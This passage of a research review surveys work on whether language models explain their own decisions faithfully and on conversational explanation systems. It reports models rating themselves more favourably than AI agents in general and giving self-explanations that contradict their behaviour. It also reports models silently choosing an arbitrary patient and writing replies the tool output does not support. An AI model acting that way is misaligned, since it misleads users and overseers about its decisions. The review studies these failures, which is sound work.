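| Factory scheduling | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Dam control | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
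| Average | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

The average error rates are 15% for Qwen3.5, 30% for Gemma 4 and 57% for Gemma 3. Random answers would be wrong 49% of the time. Questions about dead ends and worst actions were the hardest. Qwen3.5 did best on two classic puzzles that it had probably seen in training. It was only slightly better than chance on factory scheduling, so a model with a low average error rate may still do badly on an unfamiliar task.

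The error rates are less exact than the computed answers behind them. Gross and Spieker write that a probability counts as correct only if it equals the true value, but random answers scored between 0.45 and 0.75 on those questions, so close answers must also have received some credit. In four of the worlds, every score for choosing the safer or more promising state was either 0 or 1, which suggests there were very few pairs to test. Those scores count as much towards the average as scores based on 20 cases.

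Gross and Spieker argue that a language model must pass such tests before it can explain any policy faithfully, because explanations consist of claims about what is optimal or safe. Many explanations do, but "This policy always moves right when it can" makes no such claim. It could faithfully describe a bad policy, and a language model could give it without knowing the best move. Knowing that moving down is better also gives a language model no evidence of why a policy moved right. The experiment included no policies to explain. The same software could analyse a particular policy by following only the actions it chooses. It could then check a claim that moving right gives this policy a 20% chance of falling into the hole, but not a claim that the policy took the hole into account.

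## Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

A language model often explains itself better than another model can, but the advantage is small in most tests and absent in some. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) replaced models' explanations of their own answers with explanations from other models. The replacements kept 88% to 95% of the originals' value for predicting what the original models would do next. Tests of fine-tuned explainers have found a larger advantage for self-explanation on narrow tasks, but none on a broader task.

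If a model has privileged access to its own decision process, having an outside model explain its predictions loses information, even if the outside model is more capable. Without that access, the model's explanation of its own decision is no more trustworthy than one from an equally informed outside model, and developers can use whichever explainer is cheaper or more accurate.

### The standard test

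Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans. Researchers collect thousands of its decisions, change one detail in each application, and record whether the decision changes. They fine-tune the bank's model on part of this record and an outside model on the same part. Both then predict the effect of new edits. With $D_T$ as the evidence about the target, the quantity of interest is

$$\text{accuracy}(\text{target trained on } D_T) - \text{accuracy}(\text{outside model trained on } D_T)$$

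If the target model predicts its own behavior better than an outside model given the same evidence, it must have used something besides that evidence. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, trace this comparison to a 2024 paper by Binder and colleagues. Differences in the models' general ability can distort the result, so researchers either use a stronger outside model or run the test twice, with each model as the target once.

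Counterfactual simulation is a version of the test that needs no training. A third model, the predictor, uses each model's explanation to predict the target's answers to related questions.

### Evidence for an advantage

Mayne and colleagues used the version without training. They turned seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, into questions with two possible answers. The predictor always sees the target's original answer, and makes each prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The related questions come from the same dataset and differ in at most two features, which keeps them realistic. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

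$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the increase in predictors' accuracy when they see an explanation, divided by the largest increase possible. If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the NSG of self-explanations ranged from 11% to 37%.

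The researchers tested for privileged access by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. They used the three best models from each family.

| Family of the target | Self-explanation | Outside explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
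| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

All five differences are statistically significant, and self-explanations also beat those of stronger models. But for predictors that start out wrong 30% of the time, three points of NSG amount to about one more correct prediction in 100. Most of these models write out reasoning before they answer and can reread it when they explain, which may account for some of the advantage. The Gemma models don't write this reasoning and had the smallest advantage.

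The outside models in this test were at a disadvantage because each had explained its own answer and had no information about the target's other answers. One model may give age more weight than another when it assesses heart disease, and also mention age more often in its explanations. Those explanations would then predict its behaviour better than another model's would, even if it could not observe its own reasoning. An outside model that had learned from several hundred of the target's decisions might produce explanations that predict the target's behaviour equally well.

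*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* gives both explainers such evidence and reports much larger differences. The target model is Qwen3-8B. In one task, the target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and the explainer must predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what. In another, the researchers run the target on "Paris is the capital of" but replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer must predict the effect on the answer. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right.

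| Explainer | Hint removed | Activations replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The last row shows that asking is not enough. Without fine-tuning, Qwen rarely predicted that removing a hint would change its answer.

Part of the 25-point gap on hints has a simple explanation. To predict its answer without the hint, Qwen can work out the answer to the question as it normally would, while Llama needs to know which mistakes Qwen makes. But Qwen also did better at predicting whether the answer would change at all, with an F1 score of 87 compared with 70 for Llama. (F1 combines missed changes and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.)

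In the activation task, Llama had to read numbers from another model's internals, so the two explainers did not have equally usable evidence. A third task shows how much this matters. Explainers described what kind of text activates a given direction inside a target model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a language model rated how well each description matched a reference, from 0 to 100. Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76, but the older Llama 3 8B and an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B both scored 77. Qwen3-8B scored 70. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64, or 74 if the researchers first trained a layer to translate the activations for it. Having internals similar to the target's helped, and the target's close relatives also have similar internals.

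Fine-tuning a model to explain itself also changes its behaviour, so its training examples gradually go out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether the explanations go out of date as well. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations $e$ of its original behaviour, in answer to questions $q$, while limiting how far that behaviour could move:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p_M(e \mid q)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{KL}\bigl(p_{M_0}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_M(y \mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

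The first term falls as the model $M$ learns to give the recorded explanations. The second, a penalty weighted by λ, measures how far $M$'s answers $y$ to ordinary inputs $x$ have moved from those of the original model $M_0$.

The behaviour still drifted. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the trained model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts, and 63% for refusals. The training data contained no information about the new behaviour, so the explanations must have depended on the model's current weights. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

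The model could also explain behaviour that it had learned separately. The researchers taught Qwen answers to nonsense questions, with no explanations for them, while training it to explain its answers to ordinary questions. Qwen then predicted the effect of hints on its answers to the nonsense questions with 90.5% accuracy. A version that had never seen the nonsense questions predicted those effects only at chance level.

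Training Qwen on explanations of another model's behaviour also worked, though less well. Guo and colleagues replaced all of Qwen's training explanations with explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour, only 53% of which were right for Qwen. Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. These experiments don't compare Qwen with an outside model that had evidence about the new behaviour, so they can't establish how much an outside model would miss.

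### Evidence against

Karvonen and colleagues ran the standard test on a much wider range of behaviour. Their system searches a model's replies, mostly to real users' prompts, for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code that picks a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min". After the system renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 replies.

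Each experiment becomes a yes-or-no question about whether a specific edit would change the behaviour. The answer is yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 such questions about themselves, and separately on the same number about each other. After this training, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. All four trained models matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, although Opus had no training on either target and saw only the conversation and the proposed edit.

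Karvonen and colleagues also let Opus use three tools that describe the target's activations, including the natural language autoencoders described earlier, but none improved its predictions. The tools usually identified both the edited feature and the behaviour, but seldom a link between them. For edits that changed Gemma's behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions included such a link in 0.6% of cases.

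Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would behave in a certain way, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They ran nine evaluations on 12 models, three of which were existing models with reasoning switched on. Each evaluation covered many situations, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual frequencies across them.

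| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a general description | +0.04 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | +0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, with the same questions | +0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

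The 0.35 overstates the advantage of other models, because averaging several answers removes random error and the target gave only its own. Comparing one model's answers with another's is fairer, and it showed almost no difference. Models' answers about themselves correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. This is still evidence against self-knowledge, since the models were evidently describing AI assistants in general.

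Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. Given only a general description, they estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. Records of past behaviour gave them no special advantage in predicting themselves either. When the prompt included a model's measured record, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did (0.28 compared with 0.19).

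In some evaluations, self-knowledge could add little. Almost all the models were weaker in the same school and university subjects, so only about 4% of the reliable variation in their accuracy was specific to one model. In evaluations of whether agents follow a company's policies, this share reached about 97%, but the models still predicted their own performance poorly. Those predictions were harder because the model was given only the opening of a long interaction.

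Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object to what researchers infer from positive results. They argue that introspection in the strong sense requires both privileged access and a representation of the model's own internal states. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold could be right every time without having such a representation.

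Singh and colleagues also found that some tests do not even establish privileged access. In one, models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. A simple classifier given only the input did at least as well, so the models could have succeeded without using any information about themselves. In another, models reported whether someone had tampered with their activations. When Singh and colleagues instead added an instruction to the prompt saying that the model was obsessed with some topic, several models often reported this as tampering, so they may only have noticed that something was unusual.

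Privileged access is enough for someone choosing an explainer, because the explanation only has to contain information that an outsider lacks. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues in which models learned to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and then reported those weights accurately. Such a report would be valuable as an attribution even if the model had merely stored the weights as facts about itself.

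### Which differences could explain the disagreement

| Study | Trained for the task? | What the model produces | Outside comparison | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | No | Explanation of one answer | Different family, same answer | Self, slightly |
| *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* | Yes | Prediction for one input | Different family, same training data | Self, clearly |
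| Guo and colleagues | Yes | Prediction for one input | The model's own earlier behaviour | Current self |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Yes | Prediction of whether an edit matters | Different family, same training data | Neither |
| Blandfort and Pawar | No, in the main tests | Frequency over many inputs | Many models, often with similar behaviour | Others, slightly |

Training can't explain the pattern by itself, because there are positive and negative results both with and without it.

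The type of question could explain why Mayne and colleagues found an advantage where Blandfort and Pawar did not. An explanation of one answer concerns a computation the model has just performed, but Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run represents how often a model behaves a certain way across many situations. If so, a model could have privileged information about why it refused one loan and still be unable to report how often it refuses loans. Blandfort and Pawar's fine-tuning experiments are consistent with this. Models trained to predict their responses to single prompts got better at that task but not at predicting their general tendencies.

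The choice of outside model also affects the comparison. Mayne and colleagues excluded models from the target's family. This probably made the advantage of self-explanation larger, since models closely related to Llama described its internals as well as Llama did. Blandfort and Pawar's outside models often behaved like the target, which made them good predictors of it.

Both fine-tuning studies used Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, so similarity can't account for their disagreement. The most obvious remaining difference is the range of behaviour they tested. In the hint study, every question has the same form, so the models can learn the target's general habits quickly, and any private information then gives an advantage. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that on their more varied questions, both models may still have been learning those habits when training ended. They also say the effect may be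 fragile, since Binder and colleagues found no advantage for hints with GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Repeating the broader test with much more training data would help decide between these explanations.

### Self-explanations that flip the decision

A model's explanations of itself can be better than another model's and still be misleading. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, between 6% and 15% of self-explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it followed a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, even though the numbers were still equal.

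Predictors can't avoid some errors because a model may answer the same question differently each time. For Qwen3 32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78%. The self-explanations reached 36%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

Counterfactuals are easier to check than reasons in prose, because the model can classify its own edit. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, edited it to reverse its own decision, and classified the result. The texts were film reviews and sentence pairs. For the pairs, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from the other.

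The researchers used three prompts. The plain prompt gave the model the text and its original label. The history prompt kept the whole exchange in one conversation. The rationale-guided prompt, like the guided version of FIZLE, allowed changes only to words the model had listed as important. The table gives flip rates for six of the ten models.

| Model | Reviews: plain | Reviews: history | Reviews: guided | Pairs: plain | Pairs: history | Pairs: guided |
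|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 22.4% | 26.1% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 64.8% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.4% | 96.0% | 89.4% | 87.2% | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 16.6% | 9.0% | 11.6% | 52.8% | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8% | 75.4% | 80.9% | 80.0% | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.0% | 84.9% | 82.9% | 93.7% | 95.2% | 92.0% |

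On average, each doubling in model size raised the flip rate by 12 percentage points. Most of the gain came among the smaller models, and Llama's results on film reviews barely improved between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions. But larger models could also flip their own decisions more often because they write better edits, since an edit that clearly makes another label correct would flip almost any competent classifier's decision. The study doesn't test whether the edits flip other models' decisions as often, so a high flip rate in this study isn't evidence that a model has privileged access to how it makes decisions.

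The guided prompt produced the smallest edits in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and in 15 its edits fell most often on words people had marked as important. Its effect on faithfulness was mixed, although Kalyvas and colleagues report that it made the counterfactuals less faithful. It flipped fewer decisions than the history prompt in 13 combinations, but more than the plain prompt in 11. The harm was clearest for the Qwen models with 14 billion parameters or more, where it did worse than both other prompts on both tasks, so the list of sensible words restricted those models' edits without improving them.

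### When a model's explanations disagree with each other

A model can give an attribution and a counterfactual for the same decision, and the two should be compatible. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, checked this for entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops. They tested three language models on ten datasets. In a single reply, the model gave its decision, a score for each feature, and a changed pair of records that should reverse the decision. Their measure of agreement is

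$$\frac{\text{total score of the features that the counterfactual changed}}{\text{total score of all features}}$$

Suppose a model decides that two camera listings don't match and gives scores of 0.6 to the model name, 0.3 to the sensor and 0.1 to the price. A counterfactual that changes only the name has an agreement of 0.6, and one that changes only the price has 0.1. The table gives average results for three prompts, with whole fields or single words as features.

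| Language model | Fields | Words |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.72–0.78 | 0.21–0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28–0.43 | 0.03–0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06–0.34 | 0.05–0.24 |

This measure can understate or overstate agreement. If the records name two different cameras, changing one name to match the other is enough to change the prediction, but the other name's score then counts as disagreement. A counterfactual that rewrites every field scores a perfect 1. That may have raised ChatGPT-5's score, because only about a third of the fields it changed were among those it had scored highest. For single words, the overlap was at most 5% for all three models.

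Some disagreement is legitimate, as the chipmaker headline showed, but the attributions were also inconsistent with each other. Changing the prompt's style often changed the order of the features. Kendall's tau between the orders was mostly between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. Scores for whole fields also had little relation to the average scores of the words in them. If a model's ranking changes with the prompt, the rankings can't all be accurate unless the prompt also changed how the model decided.

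One possible remedy is to have the model use a counterfactual when choosing the important words. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, tried this with Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o on three sets of 100 reviews. In the direct version, the model classified a review and named up to five key words. In the parallel version, it first wrote a counterfactual, checked that its own label changed, and chose the words by comparing the two texts. In the sequential version, it chose the words first and used the counterfactual to revise them.

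To test the words, Tan and colleagues masked them and had the same model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment. The score is the share of reviews whose label then changed. With two words masked per sentence from film reviews, Llama scored 0.82 with the direct prompt and 0.90 with the parallel prompt. GPT-4o scored 0.77 with the direct prompt, 0.82 with the parallel prompt and 0.84 with the sequential prompt. These gains are among the largest. On short product reviews, the parallel prompt raised scores by at most 0.02, and with one word masked per review, the sequential prompt lowered Llama's score from 0.82 to 0.74.

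With 100 reviews, a gain of 0.08 means eight more reviews, and Tan and colleagues report no significance tests. They also did not try random words, so it is unclear how much of each score came from the model's ability to fill gaps. The parallel version therefore offers at best a small improvement and requires several extra requests.

Teofili and colleagues found self-explanations more useful as a first guess. Their method, ELLMER, collects attributions from three different prompts and keeps the features that appear most often among the top scores. A conventional method then tests only those features by changing them and rerunning the language model. Teofili and colleagues report explanations about as good as those from a full search, with as little as a tenth of the computation.

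## How does a system recognise which explanation a user wants?

A system recognises which explanation a user wants by translating the question into a command that software can run, such as "compute the attributions for applicant 17". Language models can now do this from a prompt, without training on explanation requests. In tests from September and October 2026, the best ones produced exactly the right command for about 90% to 94% of requests. They were less reliable when a request was incomplete or conflicted with the conversation so far. Even the right explanation can mislead people if they expect it to answer questions that it can't. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) found that people looking at one type of chart recognised only 16% of the questions it could not answer.

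### From a question to a command

Suppose a bank employee is looking at applicant 17 and asks, "Why was this one rejected?" The system has to work out that "this one" means applicant 17 and decide what kind of explanation "why" calls for. In the notation that several systems share, the command might be

`filter id 17 and nlpattribute default`

which selects applicant 17 and runs the default attribution method. The choice of operation is the intent. Details such as the applicant's number and the attribution method are slots. Once the command has run, the system presents the result, often by filling in a template.

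A user who asks "why" could equally want a counterfactual or a rationale. Developers have to choose one reading, so a parser's score partly measures whether it follows their choice. The score is usually exact match, which counts a command as correct only if its operation and every slot match a reference answer.

### Training a parser for each dataset

Early systems fine-tuned a model to translate users' questions into commands. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for models that make predictions from tables. For each new dataset, TalkToModel builds a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid command and includes the dataset's feature names. It then generates 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and commands from templates and fine-tunes the language model T5 on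 them.

The largest fine-tuned T5 model correctly parsed 63.5% of test questions about German credit, 66.4% of those about reoffending and 76.8% of those about diabetes. GPT-J, a bigger model that was given five or ten examples in its prompt but not fine-tuned, scored 38% to 45%. Both did worse on questions whose commands combined operations in ways that the training data did not include. T5 scored 24% to 51% on these, and GPT-J never scored above 15%. Slack and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

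TalkToModel also picks the attribution method, unless the user names one. It runs SHAP and four versions of LIME and compares them by the prediction gap for important features, the measure that Kroeger and colleagues later used. For each method, it adds up the gaps for the top feature, the top two and so on, up to half of all the features, then uses the method with the largest total. This spares users a technical choice, but the selection has the same bias towards sensitivity as the measure. Two applicants could also get explanations from different methods, which would make their scores hard to compare.

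*InterroLang* extended the approach to text classifiers. It trains two small add-ons to BERT, one to recognise the intent and one to find the slots. These parsed 79% to 84% of the questions from a user study. GPT-Neo, a model about 25 times larger, parsed 67% to 73% when given 20 examples in its prompt. If several intents seem likely, or a necessary detail is missing, the system asks the user to clarify.

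### Two ways to prompt a general model

Fine-tuned parsers need new training data whenever developers add operations. *LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by prompting a general language model to interpret users' requests, such as a request for the feature attributions for item 42, based on integrated gradients. The same model also makes the predictions being explained and writes some of the explanations. *LLMCheckup* tests two methods of interpreting requests, guided decoding and multi-prompt parsing.

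With guided decoding, the process would go like this:

1. A program searches a collection of example questions for the 20 most similar to the request, and puts them in the prompt with their commands.
2. The language model writes a command piece by piece. At each step, the program sets the probability of any continuation that would break the grammar to zero. After `nlpattribute`, for instance, the name of an available attribution method can follow, but an invented name can't.
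3. If all goes well, the result is `filter id 42 and nlpattribute integrated_gradient`.

The grammar ensures that the command will run, but not that it is what the user wanted. If a user asks for attributions and none of the 20 examples involves them, the language model may never be shown the right operation and could produce a valid request for a rationale instead.

Multi-prompt parsing makes sure that the language model sees every operation:

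1. The prompt lists all the operations in a simplified form, without slots, and the language model picks `nlpattribute`.
2. If its answer matches no operation, the program compares embeddings and substitutes the closest one.
3. A second prompt gives between two and seven examples of the chosen operation, depending on how complicated it is. The language model uses them to write the full command, including the item number and integrated gradients.
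4. The program removes any item number that does not appear in the user's question. If the language model had written 24 instead of 42, this check would delete the 24, although it would not restore the 42.

Wang and colleagues tested both methods on 119 questions. A simple baseline, which copies the command of the most similar example question, scored 42.2%.

| Language model | Guided decoding | Multi-prompt parsing |
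|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 47.4% | 64.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 51.7% | 75.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 64.7% | 82.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.9% | 84.9% |
| Stable Beluga 2 70B | 67.2% | 88.2% |

Multi-prompt parsing did better than guided decoding with every model. The 70-billion-parameter model got only four more questions right than Mistral, which is a tenth of its size. The multi-prompt figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers tried two limits on output length and the table shows the better result for each model. With the other limit, Mistral scored 71.4%, still well above its score with guided decoding.

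These models were current in early 2024 and are far weaker than today's. Without a user study, the results also don't show whether people got the explanations they wanted.

### Details are harder than operations

Much of the same team then built a larger test, *CoXQL* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024). They collected 1,179 questions with their commands and wrote another 112 for testing. The dataset covers 31 operations, compared with at most 24 in earlier systems. A few, such as retraining the target model on one example, were not yet available in any conversational system. Seven operations have extra slots. For example, a request for attributions can specify the number of features and one of four methods.

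On this dataset, multi-prompt parsing lost its advantage. It did worse than guided decoding with four of the seven language models tested, and better with only one. Four of the seven are shown here:

| Language model | Guided decoding | Multi-prompt | Multi-prompt with template checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 78.8% | 87.6% |
| sqlcoder 7B | 86.7% | 79.7% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84.1% | 67.3% | 86.7% |
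| Llama 3 70B | 83.2% | 68.1% | 93.8% |

The extra slots caused many of the errors. Without a grammar to restrict them, the language models tended to add details that the user hadn't requested, such as several measures of accuracy instead of one. On questions about the target model's overall accuracy and mistakes, Llama 3 70B had an F1 score of 100 with guided decoding and 8 with multi-prompt parsing. Wang and colleagues fixed most of these errors by checking each command against the user's question and a template for the operation. With these checks, Llama 3 70B scored lowest on explanations of single predictions, such as attributions and rationales, with an F1 score of 87.

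No model parsed "Top 3 important features for id 3!" correctly with any method. The correct command returns the top three features by the default attribution method. With guided decoding, Falcon and Pythia produced a command for three features but specified LIME, which the user had not mentioned. With template checks, they produced a command that used the default method but returned all the features. Exact match scores both commands as complete failures, although either would have given the user a usable answer. It would give the same score to a command with the wrong item number, which would be a much worse error.

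A small trained parser can match or beat general language models. Wang, Anikina and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Datasets for Custom Input Extraction and Explanation Requests Parsing*, translated CoXQL into German, Russian, Chinese and Telugu. They also made a dataset of requests that contain the user's own text. This dataset has just 11 intents and few details to fill in. A fine-tuned BERT recognised its intents about as well as language models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, and better than them in Chinese, German and Telugu.

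### Tool calling

More recent systems use tool calling, in which developers describe the available functions and the language model replies with the name of a function and its arguments. Many models learn to do this during general training, so developers can add a new explanation method just by describing it.

Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (*Explainability Assistant*, 2026) built a system of this kind for a model that forecasts a building's energy use. In one example, the user has just looked at item 38 and asks for the prediction and how to change it. The system should call `predict_one(id=38)` to get the prediction and `cfes_one(id=38)` to generate counterfactuals. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, 2026) adapted the system to a model that predicts heart disease. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (*SimXAI*, 2026) designed a similar layer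 to replace the parser, dialogue rules and templates of older systems. The table gives each study's main test result, for the best language model where the study compared several.

| Study | Language model | Functions | Test requests | What has to match | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krjutškov and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 | 100 | Functions and arguments | 94% |
| Barbu and colleagues | Gemma 4 MoE | 20 | 343 | Functions and arguments | 90% |
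| Nguyen and colleagues | ToolACE 2.5 (8B) | 11 | 462 | Function only | 86% |

The results aren't directly comparable, because the questions differ and SimXAI's score leaves out the arguments, which CoXQL showed are the harder part. Scores also depend on the language model. GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored only 74% to 79% on the energy questions.

SimXAI's main strength is handling follow-up questions. On three much smaller tests made up of conversations, it chose the right function for 88% to 96% of requests. In one conversation, a user asked for the prediction if a patient's glucose were 50, and then if "it" were 105. TalkToModel left glucose at 50 and set the body mass index to 105, while SimXAI changed glucose to 105. Thirty people used TalkToModel both with SimXAI and with its original parser, with the same explanation methods. They answered 92% of questions correctly with SimXAI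 and 59% with the original parser.

Barbu and colleagues report their results by type of request, which shows where recognition still fails. The table covers four of the six models they tested.

| Type of request | Cases | Gemma 4 MoE | Gemma 4 dense | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single direct request | 98 | 94% | 95% | 94% | 89% |
| Depends on details given earlier | 38 | 71% | 95% | 95% | 61% |
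| Necessary detail missing | 34 | 91% | 91% | 82% | 50% |
| No suitable function | 25 | 92% | 72% | 64% | 76% |
| Conflicts with the conversation | 15 | 87% | 20% | 13% | 60% |

When a detail is missing or the request conflicts with the conversation, the system should run nothing and ask the user. Gemini and the dense version of Gemma usually guessed instead when there was a conflict. This tendency to guess helped them when a request depended on details from earlier in the conversation, where the more cautious Gemma 4 MoE often failed to act. All six models are relatively cheap, so stronger ones may not have the same trade-off.

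In the most worrying error, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 sometimes chose patient 0 or patient 1 without telling the user when no patient had been specified. The explanation would then be accurate but about the wrong person. Some models also treated questions about treatment as requests for data and responded by running several explanations of the patient's prediction.

*Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether a user wants an explanation of a control system as a whole, of a region of its inputs or of one case. Every language model tested recognised requests about the whole system and about single cases, but some interpreted a request about a region as several requests about single cases.

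The system can misreport the result even after running the right function. SimXAI's language model writes the reply, and human checks found that 6% to 9% of its replies were not fully supported by the function's output. Barbu and colleagues prevent this by never returning results to the language model, which also keeps patients' data away from outside providers. Their system uses templates to present the results next to a list of the functions that ran. A user can notice from the list that the system explained the wrong patient, but the language model can't detect this error.

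### Questions the explanation can't answer

All these systems treat a follow-up question as a request for another explanation, but it can also be a sign that the user has misunderstood the one on screen. Xuan and colleagues studied such misunderstandings with a neural network that scores applications for a higher credit limit. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning and showed them three explanations of one applicant's score of 31.

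One explanation was a chart of SHAP scores and another was a counterfactual. The third was a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. Each curve shows how this applicant's score would change if one feature took different values and the others stayed the same. For each explanation, the interviewers asked four questions, and no explanation could answer them all:

| Question | SHAP scores | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
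|---|---|---|---|
| Which features had the biggest impact? | Yes | No | No |
| Did this feature raise or lower the score? | Yes | No | No |
| Would increasing this feature raise the score? | No | No | Yes |
| What change would bring the score to 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

People read the charts well when the charts contained the answer. When the answer was missing, they rarely noticed and made up a rule for finding it. Four people assumed that a feature with a negative SHAP score needed to increase. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the ones that had mattered most. All nine ranked features by the steepness or shape of their ICE curves and assumed the curves would look the same for other applicants.

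Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because people sometimes need hidden technical details to read them correctly. Some of the rules people invented are reasonable guesses. If each feature affected the score independently, a feature's SHAP score would equal the height of its ICE curve at the applicant's own value minus the curve's average height over all applicants' values. But the chart does not show how other applicants' values are distributed, and a neural network can combine features in more complicated ways. People could not tell from the chart when their guess would fail.

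The interviewers then showed all three explanations together, so the answer to every question was on the screen. This did not reliably correct the mistakes, because people tended to stick with the explanation they found most intuitive. One person had ranked the features from the ICE curves, saw that the SHAP scores roughly agreed, and took this as proof that the curves showed importance. Another could not understand the SHAP scores and used the curves for everything.

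People also questioned a chatbot that, much like the systems above, used tool calling to choose a suitable explanation. It gave them the information they wanted but never mentioned that their earlier reasoning was wrong. After reading the SHAP scores, one person still thought that the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones.

### Stating the limits first

Explanation Navigator adds a check between recognising the question and choosing an explanation. It goes through four steps:

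1. A language model works out what the user wants to know.
2. It compares this with a written entry on the explanation currently on screen, which sets out the explanation's purpose, how it works and what it can't show.
3. If the explanation can't answer the question, the system tells the user so and gives the reason.
4. The system runs a method that can answer the question, and shows the result beside the original explanation.

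If a user looking at ICE curves asks which feature mattered most, the system might reply that each curve changes one feature and holds the others fixed, so it shows how the score would respond but not how much the feature contributed. It would then show the SHAP scores. The system mentions only the limit relevant to the question, since a full list would be hard to absorb. Xuan and colleagues based the design on research into how people give up misconceptions, which found that correction works better when it both explains the error and supplies an alternative.

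They tested the system online with 316 people, each of whom saw either SHAP scores or ICE curves. One group saw only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. Another used a version of the chatbot that stated the limits but did not offer a second explanation. The last group used the full system. The two chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

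Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The explanation gave enough information to answer four of the questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation", and the table shows how often people gave it.

| Explanation | No chatbot | Limits only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
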